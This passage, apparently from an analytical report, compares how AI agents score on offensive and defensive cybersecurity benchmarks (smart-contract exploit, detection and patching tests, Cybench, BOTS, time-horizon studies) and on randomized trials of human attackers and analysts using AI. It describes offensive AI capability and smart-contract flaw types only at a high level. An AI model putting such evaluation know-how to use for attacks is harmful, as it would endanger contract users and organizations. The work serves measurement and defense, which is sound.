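Without the hint, exploit scores are higher than patch scores, but the hint reverses that order. Cantina attributes the hinted scores to GPT-5.3, while Peng and colleagues attribute the Patch test to GPT-5.2 and report a hinted score of 90.2%. Both sources' hinted Patch scores are well above the hinted exploit score of 74%.

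Both rows match real situations. A developer who has only the code is in the first row, and one who has received a good bug report is in the second. An attacker may also start with information, for example from a published fix that other projects have not yet installed. A fair comparison requires stating what each side knows, and the headline scores cover only the case where neither side knows anything about the flaw.

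### Errors and omissions in the answer key

Measuring recall requires a correct list of flaws. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of EVMbench and concluded that at least four entries rated high severity were not exploitable. One entry describes a trader who cancels the same order twice and collects two refunds. In the code, the first cancellation erases the order's owner, so a second one fails.

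An agent that correctly judged this code safe would lose credit in Detect. Four such entries out of 120 could lower a perfect auditor's score by 3.3 percentage points. The effect on Exploit should be smaller, because an attack earns credit only if it drains real balances in the simulation.

The list can also omit real flaws. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't reliably tell whether an extra finding is a false alarm or a flaw that the human auditors missed, so extra findings earn nothing. Detect also doesn't penalize false alarms.

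A later experiment shows how much scores can change when agents get credit for bugs missing from the human reports. *AI Smart Contract Audit* (Mansouri, November 2026) describes giving AI agents the code from eight audits that the security company Dedaub had already completed. Together, the agents found 32 of the 61 serious bugs in the human reports (52%), a list on which the auditors score 100% by definition. The agents also found 16 serious bugs that the auditors had missed. With those included, the agents found 48 of 77 known serious bugs (62%) and the auditors found 61 (79%).

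Recall also depends on which bugs count as serious. The agents found 17 of the 22 critical and high-severity bugs in the reports but only 15 of the 39 medium ones, so their joint recall is 77% without the medium bugs and 52% with them.

These results are also more recent than EVMbench's. On the six audits of contracts in Solidity, the main language for Ethereum, the typical agent found 45% of the serious bugs, up from 23% in June. The audits contained only 22 serious bugs and each agent ran once, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, detection scores from early 2026 are a poor guide to how well the agents available at the end of the year find bugs.

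### Rerunning the benchmark

When Peng and colleagues repeated EVMbench in March 2026, the best Detect score barely changed, at 47.5%. The best Exploit score fell to 61.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced GPT-5.3-Codex in first place. None of the four GPT-5.3-Codex settings scored above 49.7% on Exploit. The gap between the best Exploit and Detect scores shrank from 26.6 to 13.6 points.

Peng and colleagues ran most agents only once, so some of this movement is probably chance. Settings also affect scores, sometimes unexpectedly. GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% on Exploit at its lowest reasoning effort and 29.2% at its highest. In five of six comparisons on Detect, models scored higher with an open-source set of tools than with their developer's own, by up to 5 points.

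Most of the smart-contract flaws in EVMbench had been public for months before the tested models came out, so the models may have seen descriptions of them in training. To avoid this, Peng and colleagues collected 22 thefts that took place after mid-February 2026, when all the tested models were already available. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection rate, finding the flaw in 13 of its 20 graded incidents (65%). Five agents each tried to exploit all 22, and none of the 110 attempts succeeded.

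This reverses EVMbench's order, and Peng and colleagues see it as contradicting that benchmark's conclusion that finding flaws is the main bottleneck. But the Exploit task had changed along with the flaws. The agents worked on a copy of the real blockchain from just before each theft, rather than on a clean simulated one. They had to prepare the tokens for the attack themselves and finish with a net profit. They had six hours for each incident and no hints.

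The 110 attempts also cover only 22 incidents, so they provide less evidence than 110 independent attempts would. If attempts on the same incident all succeed or fail together, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%.

### Why other tests found so many working exploits

Xiao and colleagues used their benchmark, SCONE-bench, to test Claude Opus 4.5 on 20 real thefts that came after its training data ended. The model exploited the flaws behind 13 of them (65%). In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues reported in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, exploited the flaws behind all 12 thefts in an updated version of the benchmark, which used only incidents reported after January 1, 2026.

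Both tests counted the best of eight attempts, but retries cannot explain the whole difference. Even if each of Opus 4.5's 13 successes came from only one of its eight attempts, its average success rate would be 8% per attempt, which would yield about nine successes in 110 attempts on similar incidents.

The starting conditions probably explain part of this. An agent in SCONE-bench begins with a million units of the blockchain's own currency and has a tool that finds the best sequence of trades between two tokens. Peng and colleagues' agents failed to combine permissions, trades and flash loans, which are loans taken out and repaid within a single transaction. A large starting balance removes much of the need to borrow. It also makes the test easier than a theft by someone with little money, although a flash loan can give that person the same resources.

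The zero therefore doesn't show that AI agents in early 2026 couldn't exploit recent flaws. The perfect score in May also doesn't show that attack had overtaken defense, because Cheng and colleagues did not score Mythos Preview on repairing those 12 contracts.

### CyberChainBench

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds all three tasks from 541 real thefts. The most successful agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 37.5% on detection, 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on patching. Exploitation again had the highest score, and this time all three scores came from the same agent.

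The three tasks are graded differently, though their percentages look similar. Detection is pass or fail, and the agent must name the faulty function and pick the type of flaw from a list of five. Exploits get a graded score, which is the agent's profit divided by the original thief's, capped at 1. A patch passes only if past legitimate transactions still work and the original attack either fails or earns less than 1% of the profit it first made.

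Huang and colleagues also published the separate parts of the detection and patching scores, which makes it possible to change the endpoints.

| Endpoint | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect: function and type both correct | 37.5% | 33.8% | 37.2% |
| Detect: function correct | 50.8% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Exploit: share of the thief's profit | 43.7% | 42.3% | 20.2% |
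| Patch: attack blocked | 47.9% | 46.8% | 98.9% |
| Patch: attack blocked, legitimate use preserved | 23.4% | 21.3% | 1.1% |

Under the official scoring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both score higher on exploitation than on detection or patching. Exploitation becomes their lowest score if naming the right function counts as detection and blocking the attack counts as a patch. The looser detection standard is easy to justify, because a developer who knows which function is faulty can usually work out the rest, and Huang and colleagues found that some types of flaw are hard to tell apart.

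Checking only that a patch blocks the attack is a weaker test than also checking that it preserves legitimate use. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of attacks but preserved legitimate use in only 1.1% of cases. Huang and colleagues attribute this to trivial patches that also shut out normal users. Freezing a contract can be the right response during a theft, and Cantina advises developers to build in a way to do it, but a permanent freeze leaves customers unable to use the contract.

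### Unequal information and unequal samples

The three CyberChainBench tasks also give agents different amounts of information. In Detect, the agent gets the contract's address and the point in the blockchain's history just before the theft. In Exploit, it also learns which function is faulty and the type of flaw. In Patch, it gets all of this and the record of the original attack. Exploit and Patch agents can test their work repeatedly within a 30-minute limit and keep the best result, but Detect agents have no way to test their answers.

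The extra information alone could therefore explain why agents scored higher on exploitation than on detection. But they also scored higher on exploitation than on patching, even though they had more information when patching. Giving them the same information for both of those tasks would probably widen that gap.

The tasks also use different samples, with all 541 cases for detection, 200 for exploitation and 94 for patching. A patching case requires published source code, a contract whose owner can replace its code, and earlier legitimate transactions for the grader to replay. Differences in difficulty, at least as Huang and colleagues measured it, explain little of the gap between exploitation and patching scores. If both tasks had the same mix of easy, medium and hard cases as the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 would score about 44% on exploitation and 25% on patching. But the difficulty labels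 describe how hard a contract is to exploit, and a flaw that is easy to exploit may be hard to fix.

Training data also affects the tasks unequally. Claude Opus 4.7's detection score was 36.3% on thefts before 2025 and 20.9% on later ones, which happened after every tested model's training data ended. Its exploitation score fell much less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. Exploitation therefore led detection by about 9 points on the older thefts and about 18 on the later ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that published accounts of a theft help a model recognize the flaw more than they help it write working code.

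### What a gap between modes can show

In BountyBench, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that Codex CLI scored higher on Patch, where the task includes a description of the flaw, than on Exploit. Patching agents in CyberChainBench also receive information about the flaw, yet GPT-5.5 blocked only 48% of the attacks, even before its patches were checked for whether they preserved legitimate use. Information about the flaw clearly matters, but it does not make every kind of repair easy.

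A gap between modes is stronger evidence when the known differences between them favor the lower-scoring mode. GPT-5.5 scored low on patching in CyberChainBench even though the agent had more information when patching than when attacking. This supports the limited conclusion that agents found it harder to produce a repair meeting this standard than to recover a dollar of the original theft's profit. EVMbench's gap between Exploit and Patch is weaker evidence, since the two modes use different flaws and giving agents a hint reverses which mode scores higher.

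Comparing agents within a mode avoids some of these problems, because every agent faces the same flaws and the same grader. In Peng and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42 flaws and Gemini 3 Pro found 20, but Gemini 3 Pro earned 11 points on Exploit and Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 7.67. If repeated runs give similar results, Gemini 3.1 Pro is relatively better at detection, whatever scale each mode uses.

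An analyst could compare the three modes by restricting EVMbench to the flaws that appear in all of them, running the same agent in each mode, and giving it either no hint or the same hint every time. Outsiders can run this test because OpenAI has released the tasks and the grading software. But the modes share at most 24 flaws, so only a large gap between scores could be distinguished from chance.

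## Dollars, expert time and contest points as shared units

An agent's Exploit score would be a percentage of attacks and its Patch score a percentage of repairs, even if it attempted the same flaws in every mode. Researchers and contest organizers have tried to express such results in a single unit, such as the dollars a success is worth, the dollars it costs, the hours an expert would need for it, or points in a contest. Measuring in any of these units means treating some results as equal, and comparing attack with defense makes sense only if those results are equal in a way that matters.

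### What a bug bounty pays for

Zhang and colleagues can report BountyBench results in dollars because its 40 flaws come from real bounty programs. Nearly every flaw has one published award for reporting it and another for fixing it, and the amounts range from $10 to $30,485. Passing a Detect task counts as earning the reporting award, and passing a Patch task counts as earning the fixing award.

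Across the eight agents tested, successful Patch tasks were worth $69,508 and successful Detect tasks $9,700, a ratio of about 7 to 1. These totals count each award once for every agent that earned it, but a bounty program would pay it only once. Counting each award once gives $14,793.50 for Patch and $5,825 for Detect, a ratio of 2.5 to 1.

The award for fixing a flaw averages only about a quarter of the award for reporting it, so patching's lead over detection is smaller in dollars than in success rates. Codex CLI with o3-high passed about seven times as many Patch tasks as Detect tasks (36 against 5) but earned only 3.8 times as much from patching ($14,152 against $3,720).

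A few large awards also strongly affect the totals. Using the benchmark's own tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 24 Patch tasks worth $11,285, while GPT-4.1 passed 20 worth $4,420. The largest award for a fix was $7,621, which is more than the difference between the two agents, so one task could explain why Claude earned 2.5 times as much.

Exploit tasks have no price because they correspond to an organization's own work reproducing a reported flaw, for which nobody receives an award. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their dollar figures leave out the harm from real attacks, which is harder to quantify. The figures therefore compare two services that defenders buy, finding flaws and fixing them, and include no dollar value for attacks that could be subtracted from the value of defense.

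A Detect award is the amount the software's owner paid for a private report of the flaw. An analyst could also treat it as a measure of attack, since passing a Detect task takes a working exploit for a flaw that the agent found itself. However, a criminal might pay more or less than the award for the same exploit, and the victim might lose far more.

### Money stolen in a simulation

CyberChainBench, the benchmark built from real cryptocurrency thefts, measures attacks in dollars. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5's exploits made $57.4 million in simulated profit across 200 cases, at an average cost of $2.39 per case. Compared with the $14,152 that o3-high earned for patches in BountyBench, this total makes AI look thousands of times more valuable to attackers than to defenders.

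But the $57.4 million is money taken from victims, and the $14,152 is what organizations paid for repairs. One CyberChainBench case is a 2023 theft of $8.6 million from the cryptocurrency project SafeMoon, which was possible because a function did not check who was calling it. A fix in time would have been worth $8.6 million if we value it by the loss it prevented, or $7,621 at BountyBench's highest rate for a fix. The first value is more than 1,000 times the second for the same repair, so most of the apparent advantage for attackers could come from pricing attacks by losses and repairs by payments.

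Pricing exploits and patches by losses would be more consistent. A successful exploit would be worth the amount stolen, and a successful patch the amount the original thief could no longer steal. Huang and colleagues know the thief's profit in their patching cases, but they score patches only as pass or fail. Even with those dollar values, an analyst would have to estimate how likely a thief was to find each flaw before the owner fixed it.

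Totals of stolen money are also unstable. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had almost the same exploitation score, 43.3% and 43.7%, but GPT-5.4 stole $25.3 million, less than half as much as GPT-5.5. GLM-5.1 scored 24.9% but stole $35.0 million, more than GPT-5.4. The score counts every theft equally, but the total depends mostly on the largest ones. In the full benchmark, the median theft was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million. One theft of $513 million makes up nearly half of the $1.1 billion total.

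Estimating losses requires the dollar total, because one huge theft matters more than a hundred small ones. The score is more informative for comparing two agents' skill, since the total may depend on whether an agent happened to solve a few of the largest cases.

### What a success costs

Dollars can also measure spending. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compares AI agents on an attack test and a defense test by how much each success costs.

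The attack test, Cybench, has 39 challenges in which an agent must get a hidden string, for example by breaking into an application or cracking a code. The defense test is BOTS v1, a public exercise from the software company Splunk. The agent searches a fictional company's security logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Correct answers are worth 10,300 points in total. After each wrong answer the agent receives a hint, which reduces the points it can still earn on that question.

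Each model tried every challenge and question three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. The table's last column is calculated from the published costs and accuracy.

| Model | Cybench challenges solved | Cost per challenge solved | BOTS points earned | Cost per 1,000 BOTS points | Cost per correct BOTS answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $1.16 | 81.0% | $6.76 | $2.02 |
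| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | $1.45 | 73.0% | $5.79 | $1.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $3.18 | 93.9% | $2.98 | $0.96 |

These costs appear to cover all three attempts, but successes are counted on the scale of a single attempt. If Opus 4.8's $94.58 total on Cybench covered only one attempt per challenge, it would average $2.43 per challenge, which is above the limit. If the costs do cover all three attempts, the real cost of one success is about a third of the amount shown on both tests, so comparisons between the tests still hold.

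With GPT-5.5, solving an attack challenge costs less than answering a defense question, and with Opus 4.8 it costs more. But a challenge and a question don't involve the same amount of work. If Splunk had split every question into two easier ones, the cost per answer might have halved without any change in the agents. Cost per 1,000 points has the same problem, because Splunk decided how many points each question was worth.

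The costs cover use of the model and a few paid internet lookups. They exclude computing infrastructure, data storage and the time analysts spend reviewing answers. At $50 an hour, five minutes of review would cost about $4, which is more than the cost per correct answer for any of these models.

The task type with the higher success rate can also have the higher cost per success. In BountyBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 45% of Patch tasks and 40% of Exploit tasks, but spent $2.04 per successful patch and $0.65 per successful exploit. DeepSeek-R1 also scored higher on Patch and spent less per exploit. A security team choosing a model to write patches might care more about the success rate, while an attacker who can try many targets might care more about the cost.

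### Correct answers and points

BOTS results also depend on whether the score is binary or graded. GPT-5.6 Sol eventually answered 97.8% of the 93 questions correctly and Opus 4.8 answered 96.8%, a difference of one question. But Opus 4.8 leads on points, with 93.9% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 91.4%. Points depend on how much each question is worth and how many hints the agent used, so a model can answer more questions correctly and still score lower.

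Points are probably the better guide for a security team, because nobody in a real investigation flags wrong answers and gives hints. The points are still lenient, since an agent that needed a hint earns part of the credit. A stricter score would count only answers that were correct the first time. Cybench also allows three submissions per attempt but does not penalize wrong ones, so its success rate is closer to the binary BOTS score than to the points.

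Some of the defensive points may reflect memory instead of skill. BOTS v1 has been public since 2017, and models may have seen its answers in training. When Kassianik and colleagues gave the models only the questions, with no logs or tools, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna earned 13.1%. A remembered answer is also cheap to produce, so memorization can distort costs as well as scores.

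### What a larger budget buys

To see how the results depend on the spending limit, Kassianik and colleagues also rescored completed attempts, counting those that had cost more than $0.80 as failures. The table compares the scores under this lower limit with the original scores. The Opus 4.8 attack figures come from a June run and differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Attack, $0.80 limit | Attack, full budget | Defense, $0.80 limit | Defense, full budget |
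|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |

Opus 4.8 scores 36 points higher on defense than on attack under the lower spending limit, and 20 points higher with the full budget. Reporting only one of these numbers would hide how much the gap depends on spending.

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending helps attack more reliably than defense. In an attack challenge, it often pays for more exploration and a chance to recover from a false start, whereas in a log investigation it often pays for more searches after the agent has overlooked the crucial evidence.

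The results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 only weakly support this explanation. Opus 4.8 gained more on attack and GPT-5.5 gained more on defense, but each gained more on the test where it had started lower. Each model may simply have had little room to improve on the other test.

DeepSeek V4 Flash is a better test because it started at similar levels on attack and defense. It gained 10 points on attack and none on defense. When Kassianik and colleagues ran it again on BOTS with a limit of $4.20 instead of $2.10, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although its total tool calls, such as log searches, rose from 4,450 to 4,938. A separate limit on the length of each attempt stopped 14 of the 93 attempts in the $4.20 run, so some of the extra money may have been unusable.

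### When a refusal looks like inability

With its original settings, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 attack attempts on Cybench and solved the other 11. Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so the model scored 9.4% on Cybench, compared with 91.4% of the BOTS points. Because of the refusals, this 82-point gap doesn't reliably show that the model is better at defense. Claude Fable 5 refused every attack challenge and scored zero, which Kassianik and colleagues attribute to its safety policy, not to a lack of ability.

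Refusals also distort costs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the second-lowest success rate on Cybench in the main comparison but the lowest cost per solved challenge, $0.42, because refused attempts end almost immediately and cost very little.

In July 2026, OpenAI verified the researchers' account, a step that can give users more access for security work. Kassianik and colleagues then retested the three GPT-5.6 models. The gaps in the table are defense minus attack, in percentage points.

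| Model | Attack before | Defense before | Gap before | Attack after | Defense after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 91.4% | +82.0 | 87.2% | 78.8% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 92.1% | +26.3 | 85.5% | 77.9% | −7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 83.7% | +4.2 | 72.6% | 71.2% | −1.4 |

The gap changes sign for all three models. Fewer refusals plausibly explain the jump in Sol's attack score, but verification was not the only thing that changed. All three models earned fewer BOTS points after verification, although they had not refused any BOTS questions before it. Kassianik and colleagues caution that the test dates and OpenAI's systems may also have differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of verification.

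The surrounding software and instructions also affect refusals. In BountyBench, o3-high refused 14.1% of the time in Codex CLI but 0.37% of the time with the benchmark's own tools, where the instructions described the agent as a cybersecurity expert working on a bug bounty.

A score that counts refusals as failures measures the public product, not the underlying ability that AISI tested on Zero Energy. It also doesn't measure what an attacker can achieve, because an attacker who is refused can switch models. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused none of the Cybench attempts and solved 86.4% of the challenges. Publishing the refusal rate beside the success rate would let readers see how much of a gap in scores comes from refusal policy.

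### Measuring tasks in expert hours

Expert time seems a more natural common unit because attackers and defenders both employ skilled people. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a chosen success rate. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method and first applied it to software engineering.

Researchers first time experts on a set of tasks, or estimate how long they would take. They run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve that links expert time to the model's chance of success:

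P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time an expert takes on a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%), and a determines how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response model with expert time in place of an estimated difficulty.

The horizon depends on the success rate researchers choose, and that choice can change how attack and defense compare. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours for both, but the slope a is 1 for attack and 0.5 for defense. At an 80% success rate, the attack horizon is 92 minutes, more than twice the defense horizon of 35 minutes.

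Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, estimated that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes on offensive tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every five months. In 2026 Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, published a larger study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes the study's estimate of a 3.2-hour horizon for the best models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the doubling time since 2024 as 5.7 months.

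The rise from 6 minutes to 3.2 hours is a factor of 32, or five doublings. But the studies were published only about nine months apart, enough for a factor of about three at either study's doubling time. Most of the difference probably comes from how the studies measured time and which tasks they used. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, lists weaknesses of the first study, which ran each task once and relied heavily on AI help to estimate human times. In a comment on that study, Peters also suggests that the reference human times could partly explain why its horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software.

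A model's horizon also depends heavily on how much text it may process. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Attack and defense horizons would be comparable only if their token budgets were too.

Using a stricter 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. AISI's longest task would take an expert about 12 hours, which is too short to put an upper limit on the horizons of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A horizon of about three hours no longer describes the best models, now that the Astra models have solved Zero Energy.

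### Why there is no defensive time horizon

All of these estimates are for attack tasks, and no one appears to have published a defensive counterpart. METR's software engineering horizon is the closest substitute, since writing a patch is a kind of software engineering. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software has been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for cyberattacks. But METR's measure covers programming in general and would miss much defensive work, such as reading logs or removing an intruder.

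To build a defensive horizon, researchers would need defense tasks that take from minutes to days, completion times from professional defenders, and graders that check more than whether one exploit still works. The 40 flaws in BountyBench would be a useful start. If security professionals repaired and exploited each flaw under the same conditions as the agents, researchers could fit offensive and defensive curves to the same flaws.

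Some defensive tasks have no obvious length. Watching a network for intruders has no end point, unlike repairing a known flaw, which ends when the patch passes its tests. An organization may spend weeks or months handling a bug report, but much of that time is waiting, so elapsed time would exaggerate the difficulty. Researchers would have to time a specific piece of work, such as deciding whether one alert is a real intrusion.

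Even well-measured horizons would equate only amounts of expert labor. Suppose a model has a six-hour horizon for both attack and defense, a typical useful attack takes an expert two hours, and a typical repair takes twenty. The model could then carry out most of the attacks but few of the repairs. An hour of attack work can also cause far more damage than an hour of repair work prevents. A horizon is therefore a good measure of how much expert work a model can replace, but the difference between its attack and defense horizons would not show which side benefits more.

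### Points in the AI Cyber Challenge

Contest organizers avoid the search for a natural unit by choosing the weights themselves. According to *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, a proof of a flaw was worth 2τ points in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and a patch 6τ, where

τ = 0.5 + 0.5 × (time remaining / time allowed)

The organizers then multiplied a team's total for each challenge by

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4

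where r is the share of the team's submissions that were correct. The penalty is negligible at 90% accuracy and reaches 13% at 40%, which matches the figures that Zhang and colleagues give in *SoK*.

The 3:1 weight reflects the developer time that a patch saves, and the organizers applied the same reasoning to other submissions. Competitors earned at most 1 point for judging whether an automated warning was real, because this saves less work than a proof. They could earn up to 7 points for correctly grouping findings that belonged to one flaw, but they lost points for a wrong grouping because it wastes a developer's time.

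A patch also had to preserve the program's functions and stop every valid proof of the flaw that any team had submitted. In the semifinal, teams could earn points for a patch only if they had their own proof of the flaw. The organizers dropped that rule for the final because it penalized systems that were good at patching but weak at finding flaws.

The result of a contest can depend on the 3:1 weighting of patches to proofs. In an invented example, one team submits 10 proofs and 2 patches, and another submits 4 proofs and 4 patches, all correct and submitted immediately. Both teams score 32 points at the contest's weights. The table gives their totals under different patch weights, with each proof counted as 1.

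| Value of a patch | 10 proofs and 2 patches | 4 proofs and 4 patches | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 proofs | 10.5 | 5 | First team |
| 1 proof | 12 | 8 | First team |
| 3 proofs | 16 | 16 | Tie |
| 5 proofs | 20 | 24 | Second team |

The first row uses the approximate ratio of awards for fixing flaws to awards for reporting them in BountyBench. Relative to finding a flaw, a repair is worth about twelve times as much in the AI Cyber Challenge as in those bounty programs. Both values can be reasonable. Bounty programs mainly pay outsiders for information that the developers lack, and the developers can often write the repair themselves. In the challenge, DARPA wanted systems that could both find and repair flaws without people.

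The other rules can also break the tie. If the second team submits its patches halfway through the allowed time, its total falls to 26. If instead half of the first team's submissions on every challenge are wrong, the 6% penalty lowers its total from 32 to 30.

The weights also change what a real result seems to show. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* reports finding 28 flaws and patching 14 of them. If we ignore deadlines and accuracy, patches would earn 60% of the combined points for proofs and patches at the contest's 3:1 weight in favor of patches, but only 11% at the bounty ratio.

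None of these weights compares attack with defense. The contest organizers add the points for proofs and patches together because both help the developer. If an attacker had the same proof, it would be a harm to subtract, and the developer time it saves would not justify valuing it at a third of a patch. Comparing attack with defense would need a different exchange rate, based on the damage an exploit causes and a patch prevents.

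When people disagree on a weight, an analyst can publish the weight at which the conclusion changes. For the two invented teams, that weight is exactly 3, so anyone who thinks a patch is worth more than three proofs should prefer the second team.

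## Trials with human participants and scores given by reviewers

Almost all the scores so far come from AI agents working alone, so they don't measure uplift, whether they are expressed in points or dollars. Measuring uplift requires a randomized trial, in which participants are randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Researchers have run such trials on attackers and on defenders, but no published trial appears to cover both.

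### Novices and technical users attempting attacks

In a study for AISI, RAND gave 157 people cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three attack chains, each a series of linked steps toward a complete attack. The challenges covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Participants had eight hours. Half could use 2025 models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI.

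On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Most of the study's uplift estimates were not statistically significant, and almost no one finished the harder chains with or without AI.

A trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. If half the participants were novices, each novice group had about 39 people. With completion rates near 50%, an 18-point gain would then have a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +40 points.

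Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to start. A score that gives partial credit for each question would therefore probably show more uplift than the completion rate does.

Novices who finished a challenge worked 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were also not statistically significant. Comparing only the people who finished loses some of the benefit of randomization. If AI helps weaker participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, their slow times make AI look less helpful.

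Refusals also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that half, or one in five of the whole AI group, needed three or more follow-ups.

### Agents on the same challenges

A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

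This result compares agents with people, so it measures autonomous performance and not human uplift. It is still very informative about what a novice can now do, since anyone who can install Claude Code can get the same help. On the harder chains, that help could raise a novice's chance of success from almost zero to near certainty. A trial would have to check how many novices can install Claude Code, which RAND concedes some may find daunting.

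The reported times and costs may also be slightly too low for an attack started from scratch, because one model used progress that a different model had already made on the target.

The small gains in the 2025 trial are therefore a poor guide to what attackers can do with current agents. Sperisen and colleagues add that AI may be helping defenders too, and that offense-only tests don't measure this uplift. In biology, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight biosecurity-relevant sets of tasks, but no biology trial appears to score harmful and protective tasks in comparable designs.

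### Analysts with AI assistants

Most defensive trials study analysts in security operations centers, the teams that investigate an organization's security alerts. Microsoft ran the best-known early trials on its own assistant, Security Copilot. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) asked people to summarize an incident, analyze a script, write an incident report and choose a response, and gave half of them the assistant.

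In one Microsoft trial, novices were 44% more accurate and 26% faster with Copilot, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. Microsoft says another trial tested 147 security professionals. However, *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of such tools, cites a finding that experts were about 26% slower with AI on a response task. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cautions that Microsoft was evaluating its own product, that the trial was unblinded, and that nobody has independently replicated it.

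The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, randomly assigned 148 analysts to investigate two alerts with or without a product from Dropzone AI. Graders compared the analysts' answers with ideal responses written by experts. Dropzone supported the study, but the Alliance says the company had no influence on the content.

In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) at Google asked analysts to summarize past incidents, either from scratch or by editing a draft from Gemini 1.5 Flash. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) tested patching in a small pilot with GPT-4o mini, an older model. The table compares these three studies.

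| Study | People | Accuracy or quality with AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 | 22% and 29% more accurate on the two alerts | 45% and 61% faster |
| Kramer and colleagues | 18 | Reviewers preferred the AI-assisted summary in 77% of comparisons | 250 seconds instead of 310, not significant |
| Biolo and colleagues | 8 | 50% of patches passed the security tests, against 44% | 13.8 minutes instead of 15.6 |

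Even within defense, these results are hard to compare. If "22% more accurate" is a relative gain, it could mean a rise of 11 points (from 50% to 61%) or 18 points (from 80% to 98%). "61% faster" could mean taking 61% less time, which is about 2.6 times the speed, or doing 61% more work per hour, which is 1.6 times.

The preference for AI-assisted summaries at Google may also have causes other than AI. Reviewers compared them with summaries analysts had written during the original incidents, not with the ones participants wrote from scratch in the experiment. People who know researchers will study their work may write more carefully. When the model wrote summaries alone, analysts preferred the human version in 61% of comparisons.

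In the very small patching pilot, which condition scored higher depended on the endpoint. Without AI, 9 of 16 submitted patches passed the functional tests, and with AI 8 did. On the security tests, some of which were hidden, 7 patches passed without AI and 8 with it. The conditions differed by one patch on each endpoint, so the pilot does not show which is better. Biolo and colleagues plan a full study with 60 developers.

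### How the phishing trial measured accuracy

The most detailed defensive trial tested an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) describes how Microsoft had 167 professional analysts each classify 25 emails as malicious or harmless. Of these, 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had labeled malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 got the same ordering but did not know that an agent had produced it.

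The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly. To see how analysts would respond to mistakes, Bono gave each queue one malicious email with a false "harmless" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. The table shows how often analysts classified each kind of email correctly.

| Emails in each queue | Without the agent | With its verdicts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
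| 4 malicious, agent right | 82% | 88% | +6 points |
| 1 malicious, agent wrong | 83% | 54% | −29 points |
| 19 harmless, agent right | 65% | 86% | +21 points |
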